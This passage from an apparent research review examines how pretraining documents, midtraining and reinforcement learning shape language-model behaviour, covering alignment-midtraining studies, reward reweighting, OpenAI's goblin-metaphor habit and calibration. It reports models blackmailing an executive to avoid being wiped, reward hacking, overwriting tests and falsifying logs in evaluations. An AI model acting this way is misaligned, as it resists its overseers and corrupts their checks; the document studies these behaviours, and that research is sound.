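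Adding aligned documents lowered the misaligned rate by 36 points and filtering lowered it by 14, even though the filter removed about nine times as much text as the researchers added. The amount of text therefore does not explain the difference. The synthetic documents were much more specific, since they describe what an AI does in this kind of dilemma. When a base model trained on these documents predicts an AI's choice, it is doing the task it was pretrained to do. The results so far mainly confirm that base models learn to predict text about AI as they do any other text.

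Part of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models may come from the format of the test. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option scores 50%. The unfiltered model favoured one position more than the others did. If a model answers a fifth of the questions by position alone and chooses the misaligned action on 25% of the rest, it scores 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 25% = 30%, rather than 25%. A bias of about this size could account for a few points, but not for a fall from 45% to 9%. The keyword filter was also crude and removed a lot of harmless writing about science and software, so the models' training data differed in more than its coverage of AI.

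### What remains after post-training

Tice and colleagues then put all four models through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, using about 2.2 million example conversations and 260,000 pairs of responses. The last column of the table gives the results with a prompt telling the model that it is a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. The model trained with aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time and the unfiltered model 34%. Without the prompt, the rates were 13% and 35%. The documents still made a large difference after several billion tokens of further training, even though that training included safety examples.

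However, ordinary training can produce similarly low rates. On the same test, two finished open models trained without the documents, OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B, chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time. Those models had better or longer training, and OLMo-3's post-training includes reinforcement learning, which Tice and colleagues left out. The unfiltered model's 34% is therefore a high baseline, and the documents might lower the rate much less in a model with stronger post-training.

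The most awkward result is the 21% for the model with misaligned documents, because that model ended up better behaved than the unfiltered one. Anyone forecasting from the text alone would have got the direction wrong. Tice and colleagues suggest that reading a lot about bad conduct may give a model a clearer concept of it, which makes it easier for post-training to act against. Earlier work on toxic text had supported the same idea. But part of the reversal came before post-training. The model's misaligned rate fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents had not changed, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

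The timing of the synthetic documents matters a great deal. The researchers also trained models on them only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it, using about a tenth as many tokens of synthetic text. The table gives the misaligned rate on questions with matching documents.

| Documents added | When | Synthetic tokens | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
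| Misaligned | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned | After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 42.6% |
| Aligned | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| Aligned | After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 9.4% |

Misaligned documents that came late in training left the finished model worse than the unfiltered one, as the hypothesis predicts. They also changed the base model more than did ten times as many documents spread throughout training. For facts, by contrast, Merullo and colleagues found that it made no difference whether a model reached a given number of examples early or late. A forecaster who counts documents about AI conduct also needs to know when the model saw them.

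The documents had a fairly narrow effect. Post-training removed most of the differences between the models on tests of personality traits such as narcissism. The researchers also tried adding fiction with admirable AI characters, including public-domain novels rewritten to add one, such as a steadfast AI companion for Huckleberry Finn. These stories worked much less well than documents about specific dilemmas, possibly because most of a story is about other things, or because the dilemma documents resembled the test.

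### Further training and the return of old behaviour

If post-training only hides what a model learned earlier, more training on something harmless might uncover it. Tice and colleagues reported this effect in the first version of their study, from 2025, after fine-tuning the finished models on about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The unfiltered model and the one with misaligned documents returned to the rates of misalignment they had shown before post-training, while the model with aligned documents improved.

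The 2026 revision does not support this finding. After harmless fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of similar material, about six times as much as in the first version, the models kept roughly the rates they had at the end of post-training, whatever text they had been trained on earlier. The extra fine-tuning should have given any drift back towards pretraining more opportunity to appear. But the synthetic documents and their timing also changed between the two versions, so the reason for the different result is unclear and drift remains a possibility.

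The aligned documents did not consistently protect models from harmful fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, each of which is known to cause emergent misalignment. All four models became broadly misaligned. This fits the persona selection model, in which enough examples outweigh almost any starting expectation.

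In another experiment, further harmless training removed the advantage of training on documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared documents about compassion for animals with questions and answers on the same theme. The model trained on documents scored 77% on their test, compared with 40% for the model trained on questions and answers. The documents contained about 27 times as many tokens that counted towards training, so this doesn't show that documents are the better format. After 2,500 examples of unrelated instruction training, the document model scored 47.9% and the other model 41.7%. After 5,000, the scores were 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer significant.

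Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Tice and colleagues found a more durable effect because their documents came before any instruction training, not after it. That can't be the whole explanation, because Brazilek and Tidmarsh saw a similar loss in another experiment, which started from a base model. They also used far less text, a few thousand documents compared with half a billion tokens. One effect did last through instruction training. Models trained on the animal documents, which never mention people, remained more compassionate towards people than models trained on documents about urban density.

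Hu and colleagues found that realistic post-training removed the worst effects of their documents, including the attempts to overwrite tests, but left some weaker ones, such as a greater tendency to agree with a user's politics. They also took models that reasoned very little about reward after post-training and trained them with reinforcement learning in a simple environment where reward hacking increased their reward. All the models learned to hack, but those trained on documents about Claude hacking its rewards reasoned about reward much more often afterwards. Text may therefore affect what a model learns next even when it has no visible effect on the model's current behaviour.

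### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak, Raymond and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the results hold for a more capable model with the kind of post-training that commercial developers use. The team started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents released by Tice and colleagues, trained another on the same amount of the misaligned documents, and left a third without either. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. The team left out safety training so that it could not hide the effect of the documents.

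On the two-option questions, the model trained with aligned documents did best, the one trained with neither kind came next, and the one trained with misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than among the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and all three models chose the aligned action much more often than those did.

The order did not hold on seven tests of conversation. These included prompts from real ChatGPT conversations that tend to elicit deception, and a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone who plans to replace it. On five of the seven, the kind of document made little difference. The model trained on aligned documents did better on blackmail, but the model trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both did at least as well on every test as the model trained on neither. The OpenAI team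 suggests that training on text about AI safety may have helped however the stories ended, because it made the subject more prominent to the model. In the smaller models, extensive training on text about misaligned AI also seemed to help somewhat.

The three models' averages did not differ significantly in tests where they worked as agents and could falsify logs, secretly break rules or cheat on coding problems that have no honest solution. Further reinforcement learning changed the scores more than the documents did. During this training, the models became more aligned on every conversation test except blackmail, although the training rewarded only solving problems.

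### Anthropic's documents about Claude

Two months later, Anthropic reported that documents can change how an agent acts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models had sometimes resorted to blackmail in a test. In the fictional scenario, company emails reveal that an executive is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. The researchers concluded that the safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so when the model acted as an agent, it fell back on expectations from pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

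If that is right, training on better stories should improve behaviour. The researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AI systems that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The stories did not involve blackmail or resemble the test scenarios, but they significantly reduced misaligned behaviour. A larger set of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Fiction had done little to improve the behaviour of Tice and colleagues' models. Anthropic's stories were probably more useful because they narrated the characters' reasons for acting well, though Anthropic's models were also more capable.

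The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in an environment that encourages it. Training on chats can also produce such a result. In a separate experiment with Claude Sonnet 4, training on just 3 million tokens of chats in which the assistant advises a user on an ethical dilemma cut misaligned behaviour from 22% to about 1%, averaged over three scenarios.

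The researchers also checked whether models had only memorised the constitution. Models that answered questions about it more accurately tended to blackmail less, which suggests that the knowledge affected their conduct. But the models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, so they had not fully applied the description to themselves.

A model can state a belief it learned from documents without the belief having the intended effect, so what it says about good conduct after such training is weak evidence of what it will do. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The aim was to stop the model, when it later learned to hack rewards, from inferring that it was a bad character and becoming misaligned in other ways. The model expressed the belief and defended it in debate and under adversarial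 prompts, but the documents did not prevent the wider misalignment. Inoculation prompts, which present the hacking as acceptable while the model is learning to hack, did keep misalignment close to the level of models that never learned to hack.

### Explaining the disagreement

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) mainly examines whether such effects survive post-training, and describes the evidence on that question as mixed. The three largest studies differ in several ways at once.

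| | 6.9-billion-parameter models | OpenAI's model | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | AI systems choosing well or badly in specific dilemmas | The same collection | Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI |
| Amount | 0.5 or 5.5 billion tokens | 0.34 billion tokens | From 14 million tokens upwards |
| Stage | Throughout, or near the end of base training | After pretraining | After pretraining |
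| Post-training | Supervised and preference training, with some safety examples | Supervised training and reinforcement learning on reasoning, without safety training | Supervised training, then in some runs reinforcement learning for harmlessness |
| Tests | Two-option questions | Questions, conversations and agent tasks | Agent scenarios, questions about values and automated audits |

The number of tokens and their timing in training are unlikely, on their own, to explain why Tice and colleagues and OpenAI got different results. In Tice and colleagues' small models, half a billion tokens near the end of training were enough to leave a gap of around 30 points between the finished models, and OpenAI used two-thirds of that amount at a similar point. The same number of tokens could still have less effect on a model that has had much more pretraining. Model size may matter too. A more capable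 model might recognise the misaligned option more easily and avoid it whatever it had read, which would fit the high scores of all three OpenAI models.

The kind of test explains more of the difference between the two teams' results. The only test they share is the two-option questions, where they agree on the direction of the effect. Tice and colleagues did not test conversation or agent work because their models were too weak for realistic versions, so OpenAI's null results there do not contradict anything they measured. Those null results do weaken the assumption that a model that picks the aligned answer will also behave well as an agent.

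Blackmail was the only conversation test on which OpenAI's models did not improve during reinforcement learning, and the only one on which training on the aligned documents gave better results than training on the misaligned ones. Anthropic's documents also reduced blackmail. These results fit the suggestion by Kutasov and colleagues that the training text matters most where later training doesn't reach. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from a single scenario and the two companies used different documents.

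An experiment could separate these explanations by starting from OpenAI's three models as they were just after midtraining. Researchers would make three copies of each model and give the first supervised and preference training, the second reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and the third reinforcement learning for harmlessness. They would then run the question, conversation and agent tests on all nine models. If the documents affected agent behaviour in the models given preference training but not in those given reinforcement learning on reasoning, reinforcement learning had erased the effect. If they didn't affect it after any of the three kinds of training, what the models learned from the documents had never extended beyond questions like those in the dilemmas. Repeating the reinforcement learning on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, with only the question test, would help show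 whether model size matters.

Two additions would make the result easier to interpret. A fourth starting model, trained on documents that discuss AI safety without showing how any AI behaves, would show whether the subject alone improves conduct. The researchers would also need to record how often each model detects that it is being tested. The OpenAI team warns that documents about AI safety could make a model better at detecting tests, in which case it might score well without behaving better outside them.

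## Does reinforcement learning create behaviour or reweight what was there?

When OpenAI tested alignment midtraining, further reinforcement learning changed the models' scores more than the midtraining documents did. The implications for a forecast depend on where the changed behaviour came from. If reinforcement learning only makes some of a base model's responses more common and others rarer, the training text still limits what the finished model can do, though not how often it does each thing. The repertoire claim is false if reinforcement learning produces responses that the base model would never have given. Most experiments on this question use mathematics or code, because a program can check each answer and reward it with 1 or 0.

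### The optimum under a KL penalty

Developers often combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which helps to keep the model's language fluent. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, give the objective in a form equivalent to the one below. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to response y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. Training aims to maximise

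Σ π(y) r(y) − b KL(π||π₀),

where b is the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/b) / Z,

where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/b), which makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = b ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + b ln Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

b ln Z − b KL(π||π*).

Training cannot change Z, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which means π = π*. Each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/b). This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model in place of the prior.

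Now suppose that successful responses earn 1 and all others 0, and that the starting model succeeds with probability p. At the optimum, it succeeds with probability

p e^(1/b) / (p e^(1/b) + 1 − p).

In other words, training multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/b).

| Starting probability | Penalty strength b | Odds multiplied by | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
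| 1% | 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 22,026 | over 99.5% |
| One in a billion | 0.05 | 485 million | 33% |
| 0 | any | any | 0 |

The optimum only reweights the responses the model could already give. If one correct solution was twice as likely as another at the start, it still is. A response with a probability of zero stays at zero, but a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so no response starts at zero. Someone who saw a model go from one success in a billion tries to one in three would surely say that it had learned something new. Whether reinforcement learning creates behaviour therefore depends partly on how small a probability counts as none.

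### Training without the penalty

As b gets smaller, the starting model affects the optimum less. At b = 0.01, training would multiply the odds by about 10^43. Some developers drop the penalty altogether, and Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) do so by default in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. The objective then no longer depends on the starting model, and all models that always succeed score equally.

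The starting model still matters, because the model learns from its own attempts. Each standard run by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues consists of 102,400 attempts. A model that succeeds once in a billion attempts has about a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding even once in a run of this length. The formula gives an optimum of 33% for such a model at b = 0.05, but training would almost certainly never move towards it. With a weak penalty or none, training is limited by exploration, meaning which responses the model happens to try.

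GRPO, the algorithm used in most of the experiments below, makes this limit easy to see. The model attempts the same problem several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, no reward differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

### Many tries at the same problem

Researchers estimate what a model can reach by exploration with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

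pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. A high pass@k is therefore evidence of coverage, meaning the model already assigns usable probability to successful responses.

Reinforcement learning can raise the share of problems a model solves in one try while lowering the share it solves at least once in many tries. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test on any given try, and reinforcement learning produces a model that always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model scores 80% however many tries it gets. The base model scores 1% on average with one try but overtakes the trained model at 161 tries.

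*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found curves that crossed in this way. In mathematics, it compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one try, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 tries. Results were similar for code and visual reasoning, although the starting models there had already received instruction training.

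With so many tries, a model might reach the right number by faulty reasoning. To check, the researchers read the models' reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems each had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. In code, a program has to pass a whole set of tests, which is unlikely to happen by luck. The researchers also found that the trained models' solutions were already reasonably probable under the base models. They conclude that current reinforcement learning methods make models find good solutions more reliably but don't give them new ways of reasoning. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did extend what it could solve.

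The crossing curves are worse than pure reweighting would produce. At its optimum, pure reweighting never lowers the chance of success on any prompt, so pass@k should not fall at any k. A real model uses one set of parameters for every prompt, so strengthening a method that solves most problems probably weakens other methods that a few problems need.

Most users wouldn't notice the loss, because they don't try a problem 256 times and check every answer. The tests covered models from 2024 and early 2025, and the models tested on mathematics had mostly trained on two sets of school and competition problems. Yue and colleagues suggest that training at a larger scale, or with many rounds of interaction with an environment, might do more.

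### Which habit wins

Nobody outside the developer knows exactly what data the Qwen models in these comparisons were trained on. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on public mathematical text and several collections of worked problems. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are short programs in two different styles, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary prose. Each style has recognisable features, so the researchers could tell which collection a model was imitating.

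In a 150-million-parameter model trained on all three, reinforcement learning on grade-school problems made nearly every solution follow the TinyGSM style within the first pass through the problems. Accuracy rose most during this shift. Pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of training. With a penalty ten times as strong, the model still wrote some solutions in prose and reached about the same accuracy, and its pass@64 did not fall.

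Reinforcement learning usually, but not always, settled on the most accurate style, and that style was sometimes not the most common. One base model wrote 62% of its solutions in the style of OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% in that of TinyGSM, and reinforcement learning settled on TinyGSM. The researchers then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining text. The new base model used the styles in similar proportions, and its TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate, but reinforcement learning settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and the final model was less accurate. The outcome also depended on model size. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on all three collections settled on prose, which had been its least common style.

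These results support the repertoire claim, since each model ended up with a style from its pretraining text, but they also make forecasting look harder. The text contained several candidate styles, and even someone who had sampled both base models would probably not have predicted that they would end up with different ones. The formula doesn't explain the difference either, because at the optimum two correct solutions to a problem keep their original proportions. The outcome seems to depend on the course of training as well as on the reward and the starting probabilities.

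### Results that look like new abilities

Other experiments seem to show models learning something new. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes one by Yuan and colleagues (2025), who taught models individual functions, such as f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). The models then learned the combination through reinforcement learning and could apply the skill in new settings. On this account, a model may have all the parts it needs but lack complete solutions.

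In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) suggest that researchers have blamed reinforcement learning for an effect of supervised fine-tuning, the stage before it. The team pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematical, and saved checkpoints along the way. They trained one copy of each checkpoint directly by reinforcement learning and put another through supervised fine-tuning first.

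Direct reinforcement learning on a model pretrained on only 4 billion tokens raised pass@1, the share of grade-school problems solved on the first try, from about 2% to 18%. It also substantially raised pass@32, the share solved at least once in 32 tries. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning still improved pass@1, but pass@32 fell slightly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen solutions to the same questions during fine-tuning, which left it little to discover through reinforcement learning.

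This explanation doesn't fit all of the earlier evidence. Most of the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had also gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and their coverage still narrowed. The results may differ because Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 tries, whereas Yue's base models sometimes needed hundreds to catch up. Another possible reason is that the Qwen models' pretraining text contained so many worked solutions that it had much the same effect as supervised fine-tuning.

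Direct reinforcement learning failed completely in some runs from the earliest checkpoints, and the 18% figure excludes those runs. On harder competition problems, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the pretraining text. The added text increased the gain from reinforcement learning far more than using a model with four times as many parameters did. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it. So even in the study most favourable to the view that reinforcement learning creates new abilities, the result depended heavily on pretraining.

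### Whole solutions and separate skills

Qu proposes two measurements that a developer could make before reinforcement learning. Full-solution support is the chance that the base model produces a complete correct solution within the number of tries one can afford. Primitive coverage is how well the model carries out each step of a solution when told exactly which step to take. The measurements point to different remedies:

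- If both are high, reinforcement learning should amplify solutions that the model already finds.
- If the model knows the steps but rarely completes a solution, it may learn to combine them, provided that some attempts succeed.
- If it lacks some of the steps, it first needs other training, such as midtraining or supervised fine-tuning.

Qu tested this on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each problem required two to four operations, with at least one F and one G. The table shows success on the first try before and after reinforcement learning.

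| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed problems | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed problems | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed problems | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

All three models that had learned F and G separately could carry out either operation almost perfectly, but only Gemma learned anything from reinforcement learning. Gemma may have learned because, according to its training logs, it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries before reinforcement learning, although it had solved none of the test problems. A model that solves no test problems may therefore still solve training problems often enough to learn from them.

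The table gives much stronger evidence for full-solution support than for primitive coverage. The three models that had learned F and then seen 300 mixed problems almost always failed to carry out G by itself, but they used G correctly in some complete solutions, and all three improved. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that primitive coverage improves the prediction. Real mathematics would also be harder to measure, because a problem may have several solutions with different steps.

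### How many successes are enough

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured how many successes a run needs, in a puzzle world for which they wrote all the pretraining text. A player must open a locked chest with a key or a hammer. The key normally works 80% of the time, but in a few games the lock has changed and only the hammer works. If this happens in 5% of games, the chance that the lock has changed is 21% after the key has failed once and 57% after it has failed twice. The hammer is the better choice when that chance is above 44%, so the best player tries the key twice before switching.

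The researchers pretrained models with about 11 million parameters on 9 million games and varied how often the players switched early. When players switched in 1 of every 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to do the same, but none of 90 runs did when the rate was 1 in 232 or lower. In those 90 runs the switch became even rarer, because using the key usually worked and so earned most of the rewards.

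Before training, the researchers used the base model to calculate how many groups should contain at least one attempt that succeeds by switching. This number was the best predictor of whether a run would learn to switch. With about 10 such groups, one run in ten learned to switch, compared with half of runs at 35 groups and nine in ten at 80.

The same number of attempts can lead to different results because group size affects how many groups the model can learn from. Suppose a run makes 102,400 attempts, the lock has changed in one problem out of 20, and the model has a 3% chance of succeeding with the hammer on each attempt at those problems. In groups of four, the run covers 25,600 problems, of which 1,280 have a changed lock. About 11.5% of those 1,280 groups, or 147, contain a success. In groups of 256, the run covers only 400 problems, so the model can learn the switch from at most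 20 groups. In the actual experiment, 9 of 10 runs with groups of four learned it, compared with 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

A longer training run may learn a behaviour that a shorter one can't discover. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues allowed four or eight times as many attempts at the switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, and 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly the number predicted from the count. A forecaster therefore needs to know the training budget as well as the base model.

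In each run, the model also tended to learn to switch tools for all nine kinds of obstacle or for none. In one successful run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle, but its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general rule from the other obstacles. Trying a skill in some situations can therefore be enough for a model to learn to use it in others where it never tried it.

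The threshold of 35 applies only to this world and training method. A KL penalty raised it by about half, and a lower learning rate doubled or tripled it. The largest model in the study had only 85 million parameters. The researchers also looked at OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pretrained model, but it couldn't play whole games reliably enough for them to repeat the test.

### Choosing a method and improving it

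Having several methods to choose from also makes a large difference to how well reinforcement learning works. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model arithmetic problems in a system of 11 numbers with scrambled names. Evaluation problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations. Inversion problems give the result and ask for the starting number. Supervised fine-tuning on problems of two to five steps taught some models to work forwards, some to work backwards, and some to do either at random. The models were then trained with reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps. The table shows accuracy on these longer problems before and after reinforcement learning.

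| Methods taught | Evaluation problems | Inversion problems |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 97% → 99% | 11% → 11% |
| Backwards only | 12% → 12% | 39% → 96% |
| Both | 64% → 97% | 27% → 94% |

Within about 40 training steps, the models that knew both methods learned to work forwards on evaluation problems and backwards on inversion problems. Zhao and colleagues' models had settled on one style for everything, but in this experiment neither method suited every problem. The models also got better at carrying out a method, especially working backwards, but only when reinforcement learning used longer problems than supervised fine-tuning had. The researchers saw no new method appear.

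The accuracies of 11% and 12% show how pass@k can mislead. A random guess among 11 numbers is right 9% of the time, so 64 guesses would almost always include the correct answer, and coverage on these problems would look excellent. Reinforcement learning still made no progress on them, probably because lucky guesses share no method that training could strengthen. A high pass@k is useful to a forecaster only if the model got its correct answers by a method it can repeat.

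In a further experiment, the researchers chained small problems so that each answer became part of the next problem. If supervised fine-tuning had included chains of two, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. If it had included no chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the models could solve each part. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that this is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues. Rare successes before reinforcement learning could explain the difference, as they seem to in Qu's experiment. To test this, someone would have to sample heavily from both sets of models before reinforcement learning and count the complete solutions.

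### How informative the reward is

Developers can make up for a lack of complete successes by rewarding partial ones. Clay and colleagues tested this on a mathematics competition problem that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised accuracy to 10%. When another language model also gave credit for each of five steps towards the solution, accuracy reached 92%.

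Clay and colleagues present this as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach behaviours with almost no support in the base model. Their example is less extreme, because a model that solves a problem 3.9% of the time has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 128 tries. They also trained a version of the model to avoid the right answer, which reduced its success rate to zero. That version earned more partial credit as training went on, but it never solved the problem. Partial credit also adds information from outside the pretraining text, because someone who knew the solution had to choose which steps to reward.

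At the other extreme, a reward can carry no information. If the average reward is the same for every response, the factors in the formula cancel and the optimum is the starting model. In practice, training with such rewards still changed the models. When Clay and colleagues gave random rewards on a narrow set of 100 mathematics prompts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got better at mathematics, while an OLMo 3 model fell from 86% to about 32% on grade-school problems. Their explanation is that a model's most common responses receive most of the random rewards, so training makes them more common still, which helps a model whose usual answers are right.

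### From ability to disposition

Nearly all of these experiments test whether a model can find a correct answer. Forecasting an assistant's character means predicting which of many possible responses it will give, and the base model can usually produce the relevant ones already. When it continues a dialogue, it can flatter the user, argue, refuse or lie, because people do all of these in its training text. Under the formula, training with a weak penalty could make a manner that appears in 1% of responses appear in almost all of them. The repertoire claim may therefore be true of an assistant's conduct but of little help in predicting it, because the rewards, including those developers give by accident, would largely determine which manner prevails.

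The puzzle world has the clearest example, because how readily a player gives up on the key is a simple disposition. In the main experiments, where the switch was not rare, the base models matched the frequencies in their training text almost exactly. For a lock that changes in 5% of games, they gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two, compared with 21% and 57% for the players they had learned from. Reinforcement learning changed these figures to 10% and 77%. The models became more likely to persist with the key after one failure, when persisting was the better choice, and less likely to after two, when it was not, but they used only moves that already appeared in their training text.

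## Which behaviours of finished models would the training text not have predicted?

Reinforcement learning can also accidentally change how often a behaviour occurs, as OpenAI found when ChatGPT's models began to mention goblins frequently in their metaphors.

### The goblin metaphors

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of using words like "goblin" and "gremlin" over several generations. The company first saw the habit clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and the company investigated again.

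This time it found a link to a feature that let users choose the assistant's personality. One option, "Nerdy", told the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

The instructions explain part of this difference, since a playful writer is more likely to mention a goblin. To look for other causes, OpenAI compared responses its models had produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other responses to the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets audited, an effect nobody had intended.

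Training applied that reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but as creature words became more common with the instructions, they also became more common without them, in nearly the same proportion. The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty doesn't predict this, because it treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all prompts.

The habit also got into later training data. OpenAI reuses some of its models' responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and it found "goblin" or "gremlin" in many of the examples for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics too. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction against mentioning the creatures to the prompt of Codex,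 its coding assistant. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

The audit is good evidence that the reward favoured creature words, but the evidence that the reward caused the whole habit is weaker. OpenAI doesn't report a pair of training runs that differ only in that reward. The company also says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1, which leaves its first appearance unexplained.

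### What the text supplied

The word "goblin" and its playful associations came from human writing. Someone who tested a base model on both characters could probably have predicted that a nerdy, joking mentor would mention goblins more often than a tax adviser. But they would have had no reason to expect goblins rather than dragons, or to expect goblins in replies to people who had never selected the Nerdy setting. As OpenAI points out, if the habit had come from a fashion in internet writing, it would have appeared more evenly across the settings.

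The reward was a better basis for a forecast than the training text. Before training, OpenAI could have collected several responses to each task, scored them with the Nerdy reward, and listed the words that were more common in the high-scoring ones. Creature words would probably have been on that list. The list would not have shown how far the habit of using them would spread outside Nerdy, because that depended on the training run and on which responses the company reused.

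The case is compatible with the repertoire claim, but the frequency claim clearly fails here. The failure is unusually easy to detect, because anyone can count how often a noun appears.

### Confidence after post-training

Changes in a model's confidence are harder to see in a single answer. The usual reference for them is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites for the finding that post-training damages calibration even when accuracy improves. Later studies mostly measure the damage with the expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into M bins by confidence, usually ten, and calculate

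ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 65% of the time has an error of 0.25.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models of 4 to 70 billion parameters with their finished versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Without chat formatting, the finished versions were on average 3.7 percentage points more accurate, but their calibration error was 0.131 higher. Chat formatting raised the error by another 0.027. The increase varied widely between models. With chat formatting, the error rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B.

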